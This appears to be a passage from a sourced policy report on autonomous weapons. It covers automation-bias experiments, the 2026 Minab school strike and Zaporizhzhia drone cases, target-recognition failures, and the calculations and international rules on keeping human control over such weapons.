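Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human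 analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence, since people who know a little about a technology may not know enough to see its limits. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder and less often when they had done well during practice.

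Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. The participants also had good reason to listen to it, since in practice they identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would give about 50 per cent. The experiment shows who is more easily swayed by AI, but it is weaker evidence of how often trained operators would approve a wrong target.

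Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, using only the easier rounds, in which careful participants could see the right answer for themselves. Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

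The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it appears to count everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, including those whose first answer was already right. The analysis contains about as many trials as it would if it included every easier round with AI advice.

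Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting correct information from a computer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, didn't believe it. A rule requiring operators to distrust the computer would have prevented the loss of the Tornado but not the airliner.

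The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging but does not prove that military training caused it. They were already much better at the task during practice, getting 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the comparison group. They also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The gap in error rates remained after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment can't account for every difference between the groups. None of the cadets did the task under missile attack, with a tired crew or during a twelve-hour shift.

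The experiment could measure only errors of commission, in which people take a wrong action. This is the larger gap for autonomous weapons, because a supervisor with a veto fails by not stopping a bad attack. Neither study tested whether people notice a bad attack without an alarm.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are somewhat higher. People had approved the target before launch, so the Tomahawks were not acting as autonomous weapons, and the strike was a failure of human approval.

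The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and it gained a playground and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school as military. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against recent images.

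Sources disagree about why nobody caught the mistake. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts behind the target list. He argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause. According to a report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not exchange information.

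In September, however, officials involved in a Pentagon review described to Bloomberg a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's Maven (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds from the same investigation that Maven had recommended the site, that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the school. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

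These accounts conflict less than they seem to from the headlines. People failed to update the label, and Maven may then have passed the old label on as a recommendation. A reviewer who saw "military facility" in the database and the same site on Maven's list might have counted one piece of evidence as two. It is still unknown how much the recommendation discouraged people from checking the site again.

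Lack of time alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally look over such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but extra time helps only if reviewers get new information. The reviewers failed at noticing, the first step of the intervention window, and the old data contained nothing that would have alerted them.

There may have been a second chance to stop the attack after the first missile hit. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, while a United Nations mission counted two. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the next missile struck that room. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the strikes or whether planners had programmed them all in advance. To abort a later strike, someone would have had to be watching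 the school and have a way to send a command to a missile in flight.

### Displays, checks, workload and training

Better displays are the cheapest measure. The Patriot screen labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile without showing how broad the criteria for that label were. A better screen might have added that a friendly aircraft descending towards the airfield would meet the same criteria. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss recommended changing the cockpit warning so that it came on for every kind of IFF failure.

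The evidence on displays is mixed. In the firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, people took back more decisions from the robot when it explained possible consequences. But a 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, suggests that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or demand too much thought. Information about testing may be more useful. The cadets followed a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing, while the comparison group followed the two almost equally often.

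The operator's screen could show how accurate the software is in current conditions, which would give the operator a reason to look again when accuracy is low. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Military Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy overall and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts reached 84 per cent.

*Forced checks* have somewhat better support. The same review found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. A drone's software could require the operator to mark every vehicle near the target before it shows its own assessment. The check needs a separate source of information, or it only repeats the first mistake. In the Tornado case, the British commander recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with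 a control authority soon after take-off. This would have given the crew a chance to learn of a fault hours before a Patriot battery had to interpret the lack of a reply.

According to Albergotti's sources, a computer would normally have compared old and new satellite images of the Minab target only if a reviewer had flagged something odd. If that comparison were compulsory for every fixed target, it would not depend on someone becoming suspicious first. Such checks take minutes or hours, too long for a 15-second dive, so they should be done before commitment.

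Operators also check less when the machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. To counter this, a unit could mix fictitious targets that should be rejected into its exercises and count how many its operators approve, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

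The case for *fewer weapons per operator* is mostly arithmetic. In the example above, going from ten drones to four cuts the average wait from 68 seconds to 10. None of the experiments described here varied the number of weapons, so they don't show how many one operator can safely handle. A unit would have to measure how often questions arrive and how long its operators take to answer them, preferably at the end of a shift, and leave plenty of spare capacity for when several drones need attention at once.

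*Training* can help or harm, depending on what it teaches. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but the Patriot crew were also fully trained. According to the Ministry of Defence, their training covered generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms. A course that rewards only fast engagement teaches people to approve attacks. Crews also need to practise refusing in scenarios where the symbol on the screen is wrong, and commanders have to accept that some refusals in real operations will be mistaken.

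Whether these measures work in a particular unit depends on someone checking the results. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was not whether a human or a machine decided but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". After Minab, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported that military leaders then put off ordering the third stage for months. In that stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A force that skips it cannot count how many wrong targets its operators approve, so it cannot tell whether a new display or a lighter workload has reduced the number.

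## What happens when the battlefield is not as expected

Whoever sets a weapon's limits, writes its rules or supervises it has to guess what the weapon will encounter. Some wrong guesses do little harm. If a road is empty when the user expected traffic, the weapon finds no target and returns. A surprise is dangerous when it makes a safeguard fail without any sign of failure. The same surprise may leave another safeguard intact.

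### Five kinds of surprise

| Surprise | Example | What it defeats | Why | What may still help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object unlike the training data | A farm sprayer with a long folded boom | The target profile and the ethical governor | The software assigns the object to a class it knows, and the governor accepts the answer | An operator with a clear picture |
| Deliberate deception | A heated decoy, or false satellite signals | The target profile, the geographic boundary, and any transfer condition the enemy can bring about | The enemy controls what the sensors measure | A second sensor of a different type |
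| A change of legal status | The bus that goes back to carrying residents | Every preset limit, the governor and the runtime monitor | The sensor readings stay the same | A person with recent information |
| Civilians who arrive after launch | A family that stops beside a radar | Preset limits, and any approval a person gave earlier | The judgement about civilian harm is out of date | An operator who is watching, or a monitor that reacts to any large new object |
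| Several systems interacting | A second drone attacks as rescuers reach the first drone's target | Limits set for each weapon separately | No single weapon crosses a limit | A limit or a recall for the whole group |

Conditional transfer helps when an unexpected event changes something the machine can measure. For example, the weapon can return the decision to a person when visibility is poor or a sensor fails. But if the passengers on a bus change, no sensor on the weapon detects it, so the decision stays with the machine.

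Several entries in the last column include a person, but that person can help only if they have a working link, enough time and better information than the machine. The Patriot crew in 2003 had a minute to decide and saw a misleading symbol, and they made the same mistake as their computer.

### Recognition outside the training conditions

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program did well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently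 wrong" and blamed the training data.

For a weapon, the false confidence is worse than the low accuracy. Arkin's governor holds fire when certainty about the target is too low, but these answers would have passed a threshold of 85 per cent. A user would expect about 10 of every 100 identifications rated at 90 per cent to be wrong. At the accuracy Simpson described, about 75 would be wrong. His figures are round numbers from public remarks about one experimental program, so they are a rough illustration of the problem.

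The change of angle was at least measurable. An aircraft's instruments show roughly where its sensor is pointing, so a preset limit could have allowed identification only at the angles in the training data. Angle matters for radar pictures too. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) points out that a higher viewpoint shortens the shadows of targets, which may make the pictures differ from those in training. Engineers can write similar limits for distance, darkness and rain. They can't write one for a type of farm machine that nobody thought of, because only the recognition software itself examines the machine.

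Detectors can still fail on images unlike those they were trained on. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained copies of one detector on different collections of thermal images and tested each copy on all the collections. The task was to find drones, as an air-defence system must. On the largest collection, 3 per cent of detections were false when the detector had trained on images from that collection, and up to 76 per cent when it had trained on others. On images from a drone-mounted camera that shows temperatures as colours instead of shades of grey, the copy trained on the largest collection missed 99.9 per cent of the drones, and 98 per cent of its few detections were false.

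Small details could cause the detector to make errors even in familiar images. It mistook letters that the camera had printed on the picture for drones. In footage from another camera, it stopped detecting a drone after the contrast changed abruptly, although the drone was still visible. In images from the largest collection, it missed 12 per cent of drones over water but 68 per cent in urban areas. The share it missed rose from 38 to 65 per cent when a drone was about as warm as its surroundings.

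A better model did not solve this, as scores varied more with the training images than with the choice of model. On a scale from 0 to 1, seven models trained on the same images scored between 0.65 and 0.76, while one model trained on five different sets of images scored between 0.13 and 0.75. The model that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 per cent, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. Another missed 54 per cent, but only 3 per cent of its detections were false. An alarm that alerts a crew could use the first model, but a gun that fires by itself needs something closer to the second, and would then miss more than half of the drones.

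In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested public detectors on 3,316 new images of people, cars and armoured vehicles at military sites in France and Norway, sometimes behind trees or in snow. The best detector reached about 29 per cent in average precision, a score that combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. On a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air. By the study's definition, a 7-metre tank is small when an image 640 pixels wide covers more than about 140 metres of ground.

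The scores are a little harsh, because a detector could lose marks for drawing its box around a tank without the barrel. But the test was also easy in one respect, because Liezenga and colleagues merged military and civilian vehicles into one class, so a detector that labelled both a tank and a family car as "vehicle" was right both times. The test therefore did not measure whether a detector can tell military vehicles from civilian ones, as the principle of distinction requires.

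After extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities, the detector with the best overall score improved from 19 to 26 per cent on pictures from the air but fell from 30 to 22 per cent on pictures from the ground. A developer who adapts a weapon to a new battlefield therefore has to repeat the tests for the old one.

Adapting a detector to a new area can still improve its performance. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original images. Such methods generally need pictures of the new area, which an army may have for a front line it has watched for months but not for a town it is about to enter. Even good pictures can become outdated, because infrared images from drones also vary with the time of day, the weather and the altitude (*RGB-to-IR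 image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026).

None of these results is the error rate of a weapon in service. Arms manufacturers have secret images to train on. Larger models that combine vision and language might also perform better in unfamiliar scenes, though they need more computing power than a small drone usually carries. But the tests show that an error rate from one place can be badly wrong in another. A user who puts a rate from the test range into the wrong-match formula may get an answer that is far too low.

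### Decoys, camouflage and jamming

An enemy will deliberately create conditions in which recognition fails. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets in Ukraine because of camouflage. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. Camouflage can also endanger civilians, because commanders may respond by loosening the target profile.

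Decoys exploit the difference between what a sensor measures and what a user wants to attack. A heater under a tarpaulin can look like an engine to a heat sensor, though a camera might reveal the trick. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that programs for recognising targets in radar images rely too heavily on the background. If so, an enemy might be able to change a program's answer by altering the ground around a vehicle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, includes deliberate manipulation and jamming among the disturbances that such programs must withstand.

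Decoys fool people as well, but an operator can use evidence that isn't in the picture, such as a "tank" having stood in one field for three days without leaving tracks. Checking such evidence takes longer than the few seconds of a dive, so an operator is more useful against decoys before the weapon starts its dive.

An enemy can also use deception to exploit a weapon's built-in limits. If an army knows that a governor blocks every strike near a clinic, it can park its launchers beside one. The law forbids using protected places as shields, but the weapon would still not fire. An army can similarly jam a drone that stops attacking when it loses its link. In both cases the attacker loses a shot, which is less bad than hitting the clinic, but commanders who lose many shots will press for weaker limits.

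### When the scene changes but the target does not

Recognition can work perfectly and the attack can still be wrong, because an object's use has changed or because civilians have arrived.

Better records can reveal some changes of use at fixed sites. The school in Minab had its own website and was active on social media, according to Military Times. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare records with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for human review. This could catch a change that happened years before the attack, but not a bus that changed passengers ten minutes ago or a new, unmapped clinic.

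The arrival of civilians is easier to detect, since people and vehicles change what a camera sees. A drone with a camera could hold fire whenever it recognised a person near the target. But its software has to recognise people from an unfamiliar angle, in smoke or in the dark, and it can't detect people under a roof. Preset limits help only by reducing the time and area in which someone could arrive.

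### Several weapons at once

Suppose two drones, each limited to one attack, search the same area for military trucks. At 10:00, one of them hits a truck. At 10:08, while neighbours are pulling out the driver, the other drone finds the same truck. The truck is still hot and still the right shape, so the drone attacks it, and neither drone has broken any of its limits.

The first drone could have marked the place as off limits for the other, but only by radio. The unit could also have given each drone its own half of the area before launch. That would have worked without a radio link, though it would have kept the drones from helping each other.

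A network of drones can spread one drone's mistake. If one drone labels a tractor as a rocket launcher and passes the label to nine others, all ten report a launcher although only one has examined the object. An operator may take the ten reports for strong confirmation. The display should therefore count only the sensors that observed the object independently.

A governor that checks each strike separately will also miss cumulative harm, which matters for proportionality because the combined harm expected from ten strikes in a neighbourhood may be unacceptable even if the harm expected from one is acceptable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law assumes a discrete decision behind each attack, while a swarm's decisions arise from the interaction of many sensors and machines.

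Testing each drone alone reveals little about how drones will interact. Ten drones form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and larger groups and the enemy's systems add more possible interactions. A limit on the whole group, such as a maximum number of attacks in one neighbourhood, is easier to check than every possible interaction. If the drones cannot communicate, the user has to divide that maximum among them before launch.

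### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The main account is Kramer's New York Times report from that August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft that resembles a model aeroplane.

Its operators programmed it to fly towards a particular petrol station. Stored pictures of the terrain let it follow landmarks and stay on course. Near the station, its software was meant to choose the exact target by looking for objects it had been trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks.

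The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the tanks, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

Most of the evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials, investigators and drone experts.

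| Finding | Who reports it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | Ukrainian investigators | Nobody controlled them by radio |
| None of the roughly six drones in the group sent radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials | Nobody received video from them by radio |
| The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs | They could process images on board |
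| The unencrypted computer held terrain images | Ukrainian officials | The drone navigated by landmarks |
| Its code listed types of target | Ukrainian officials | The software could select a target |

Only the list of target types in the drone's code indicates that the software selected the target. A drone that flies by itself to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna, and one that navigates by landmarks also needs a computer. The public has only the officials' description of the list, and the code shows what the drone could look for but not what, if anything, it had selected before it hit the wall.

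Nvidia independently confirmed only that its product appears in photographs of modules from two largely intact drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the module seems weaker evidence than the code, because Ukrainian intelligence also found one in a Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

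Russia had not publicly acknowledged the incident by late August, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Even so, the findings are consistent with each other. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. An autonomous weapon is the most plausible explanation, though nobody outside Ukraine appears to have published an examination of the code.

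The drone had some preset limits. It had a specified destination and a trained set of target types, and it could attack only once because it destroyed itself in the attack. The published accounts mention no time limit, no-strike list or enforced boundary, though the drone may have had them. If the findings are right, no one could intervene after launch because the drone had no antenna to receive an order.

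The three people died because an armed drone flew into a wall. As far as anyone knows, the software did not mistake a person for a propane tank, so a more specific target profile would not have saved them. A warhead that stayed inert until the drone had a clear path to a confirmed target might have saved them, unless the drone had already armed itself for the final approach. A pilot with a video link might have steered over the building, although human pilots also fly drones into walls.

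The cause of the crash is unknown. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality. Either a difference between the simulated and real approaches or a gust of wind could explain the collision.

A successful flight might have been worse, because people had chosen a petrol station in a city before launch and exploding propane could have killed anyone nearby. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators chose "a target category, not a victim", which complicates legal blame. But they did choose the place, and that choice did not require autonomy.

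### What a radio link is worth

In Zaporizhzhia, nobody could intervene. A hypothetical example shows how much a communications link might change the outcome, and how much the outcome depends on what the weapon does when the link fails.

Suppose an army plans 1,000 attacks on lawful targets. In 5 per cent of them, civilians turn up unexpectedly, which would make the strike unlawful. The radio link works 60 per cent of the time, and an operator with a working link catches 70 per cent of these cases. The operator never stops a lawful attack by mistake.

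| Arrangement | Share of wrong strikes | Wrong strikes | Lawful attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits alone | 0.05 = 5% | 50 | 950 |
| An operator supervises, and the weapon carries on without a link | 0.05 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 2.9% | 29 | 950 |
| An operator supervises, and the weapon holds fire without a link | 0.05 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9% | 9 | 570 |

A weapon with only fixed limits is constrained entirely by what was programmed in advance. If a weapon also has an operator but carries on when the link is lost, the decision to attack passes to the machine. If it holds fire instead, it is never allowed to attack unsupervised, but the army gives up 380 lawful attacks, or 40 per cent.

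Part of the benefit of holding fire comes from attacking less. To carry out 950 lawful attacks under this rule, the army would have to plan about 1,667 attacks, and 15 of them would end in wrong strikes. That is about half the 29 wrong strikes under the rule of carrying on. Going by the percentages in the table, it would be less than a third.

Holding fire prevents 20 wrong strikes at the cost of 380 lawful attacks, or 19 lawful attacks for each wrong strike. This ratio stays the same however often the link fails, because 95 per cent of the attacks without a link would be lawful and 5 per cent would not. Jamming changes the totals:

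| Link works | Wrong strikes if the weapon carries on | Wrong strikes if it holds fire | Lawful attacks forgone by holding fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.85% | 1.35% | 10% |
| 60% of the time | 2.9% | 0.9% | 40% |
| 20% of the time | 4.3% | 0.3% | 80% |

When the link to the operator is good, it matters little whether a weapon's rule for losing contact is to carry on or to hold fire. Under heavy jamming, a weapon that carries on is almost as dangerous as one with no operator. A weapon that holds fire makes fewer wrong strikes, mainly because it rarely attacks, and its commander will be under great pressure to change the rule.

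The calculation treats link failures and civilian arrivals as independent. They may not be, because towns have civilians as well as buildings that block radio signals. If the link worked in only 40 per cent of the cases where civilians arrived, the share of wrong strikes by a weapon that carries on without a link would rise from 2.9 to 3.6 per cent.

It also gives every arrangement the same 5 per cent risk, although tighter limits on area and time could reduce that risk. If they halved it, a weapon with fixed limits alone would make wrong strikes in 2.5 per cent of attacks, fewer than the supervised weapon that has looser limits and carries on. An army shouldn't treat a video link as a reason to loosen the limits.

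The operator's 70 per cent is the least certain figure. Fatigue, automation bias and a queue of other drones could lower it, and a real operator would also stop some lawful attacks. The example covers only civilians who arrive unexpectedly. An operator may be much worse at catching a decoy or a change in a target's use that the video doesn't show.

Finally, the sum counts strikes, not deaths, and leaves out what happens after a weapon holds fire. The target may escape and kill someone, or the army may attack it with artillery and cause more harm than the drone would have. The army may also wait ten minutes, regain the link and attack lawfully.

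### Choosing between the approaches

Preprogrammed constraints work best when people can predict battlefield conditions better than they can monitor them. A drone searching for a military radar in an empty desert needs a short time limit and a small search area more than it needs an operator. Jamming does not remove these limits, and testers can check them before launch. However, the weapon cannot use anything its user learns after launch.

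Conditional transfer is better suited to places where the scene changes and a person can learn of the change in time. A drone hunting trucks near a town should normally hold fire if it loses its link. Holding fire can be harder to justify at sea. If civilians turned up in only 1 attack in 1,000, holding fire would block 999 lawful attacks for each wrong strike it prevented, and a ship under missile attack may not survive if it waits.

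Most autonomous weapons need both built-in limits and an operator who can intervene. Tight limits reduce the number of surprises, and the operator can deal with some of those that remain. The limits should be tight enough that using the weapon would be acceptable even if its link to the operator failed at launch, unless the weapon holds its fire when the link fails.

Some experts hope that the machine will handle surprises. Kramer reports an argument that future weapons should be required to include AI, because a bomb or an artillery shell falls without detecting what it will hit. A shell that could recognise people and steer into an empty field would be better than one that could not. This supports giving weapons software that can call off an attack a person has chosen, since a recognition error would usually waste a shell or leave civilians no worse off than they would have been without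 the software. The case is much weaker for software that chooses the target, because the same kind of error can start an attack that nobody intended.

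## What governments require, and who is responsible when a limit fails

Safeguards lead an armed force to call off some attacks and lose some targets, so it has little reason to accept them unless someone requires it to. So far, the requirements have come mainly from national policies and occasionally from the companies that supply the technology. Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva trying to agree on international requirements.

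### The American directive

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people read it that way. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of fighting and even the function within a single weapon. They count a commander's decision about where, when and why to use a weapon as human judgement. A drone that selects which radar to attack in an area chosen by an officer can therefore meet the standard.

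The directive is more exact about time and place. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get more input from an operator. In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second program could not supply this input. A drone without a radio link cannot get this input, so it must end the engagement.

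This rule holds a weapon to the area and time its commander intends, but it doesn't restrict how large that area or how long that time can be. A commander could comply by having a drone search a single valley for forty minutes or a whole province for twelve hours. The rule also wouldn't have protected the bus that had gone back to carrying residents, because the drone struck it within the permitted area and time.

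The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 text still applied for much of 2026. A Pentagon contract from February cites it by date, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating its definitions. It is less certain that the text was still unchanged in December. The Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, and pressure on the review process is likely to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November calls for a new command for drones and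 robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces "rapidly". The deadlines Vincent lists cover careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, not the rules on autonomy.

### What the Geneva draft asked for

The rolling text of December 2025 went into more detail about human control than the directive does. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", enough to keep both the use of a weapon and its effects within the law. The GGE on LAWS listed five measures to achieve this:

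- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- Effects that the users can anticipate and control, for instance through limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks.
- No significant change to the mission parameters by the weapon itself.
- Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both.
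- A defined perimeter, with use restricted to "military objects".

The first measure would have required a person to perform the legal analysis before an attack, which would have settled the lawyers' argument over whether this is required.

All five measures say what states "should" do. On responsibility, the draft used "must": states must ensure that individuals are accountable and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have been unlawful. It also called for realistic testing, trained operators, understandable screens and steps against automation bias.

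### What survived in September 2026

The text changed several times before the Group adopted it. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a new rolling text in June, a draft report on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September, the day before adoption. The July draft was stronger than the December text in one respect, because its paragraph 39(c), according to the ICRC, required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair asked delegations to "stop the clock" and return at 7.30 in the evening to finish.

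Delegations described the result a few days later at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The table compares the earlier drafts with what delegations said about the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

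| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report | Who described the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated" system | Reworded, with the same meaning | The Chair |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept as "control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly | Italy, United States |
| Measures for control | Five measures in December | A baseline survives, with less practical guidance | Brazil, Panama |
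| Two tiers of rules, prohibitions and regulations | Both present | Structure kept, wording of the prohibitions diluted | France, Brazil |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit | Prohibited | Not clearly recognised as prohibited | Brazil |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Required in the July draft | Dropped | Brazil, Cuba |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Dropped | Cuba, Panama |
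| Changes to mission parameters by the weapon | Restricted | Missing or left for later | France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | Left for later | France, United States |

Delegations had reasons to stress what they had lost, and some of their complaints were inexact. Brazil, for example, said that all previous versions of the rolling text had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December text uses none of these words. Türkiye's statement a few hours before the adoption still referred to mission parameters in paragraph 36(d), so some weaker wording on them may have survived.

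The weakened prohibition probably changes the law least. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and Panama stressed that the report cannot override existing bans. The loss of traceability has more practical effect, because after a wrong strike an investigator needs to reconstruct what the weapon detected and who chose its settings. The missing restriction on mission parameters also matters, because without it a weapon could widen its own search area.

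The report also records a consensus that the Group had failed to reach for years. Russia, China and the United States all joined it, agreeing on what a lethal autonomous weapon is and on the need for human control. The Chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a ship's gun that can fire by itself falls under the definition even while its crew keeps it in manual mode.

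However, Sari warns on EJIL: Talk! that the new definition may cover more than weapons. The old phrase "functionally integrated" excluded equipment such as a military weather station whose data a missile battery can operate without. If such equipment now counts as part of a weapon, it may need its own legal review.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the Group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Many of the governments that regretted the deletions took the same view.

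### Where governments disagree

Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions on autonomous weapons, which it expects to reduce some of the harm of war. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that human control is important, and that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. This position gives outsiders no standard for judging whether a country's weapons are under sufficient human control.

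The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement and wanted further work on how existing law applies. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could be useful because governments rarely publish how they test these weapons. However, the exchanges would not oblige any government to change a weapon that performed badly.

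The ICRC wants binding law that adds to the Group's text a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Besides the risk to wounded and surrendering soldiers, it warns that police forces might adopt weapons that target people and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and matching a human shape to a target profile could hardly establish that those conditions are met.

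Austria argues that another mandate only to discuss the outstanding issues would not solve them, and that governments have to work towards a concrete outcome with a clear aim. It also fears that many different national interpretations would undermine international law.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that control need not be constant or direct at every phase. It added that a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters that a human has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. Türkiye seems to be right that the text doesn't require constant control, because the definition covers weapons that attack without an operator's intervention, and a rule requiring direct control at every moment would ban all of them. It is harder to say what indirect control must include. If a commander's settings at launch are enough,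 requiring control adds little to the limits themselves. If the user must also be able to learn of a change and act on it, a drone that nobody can contact would meet the requirement only where very little can change.

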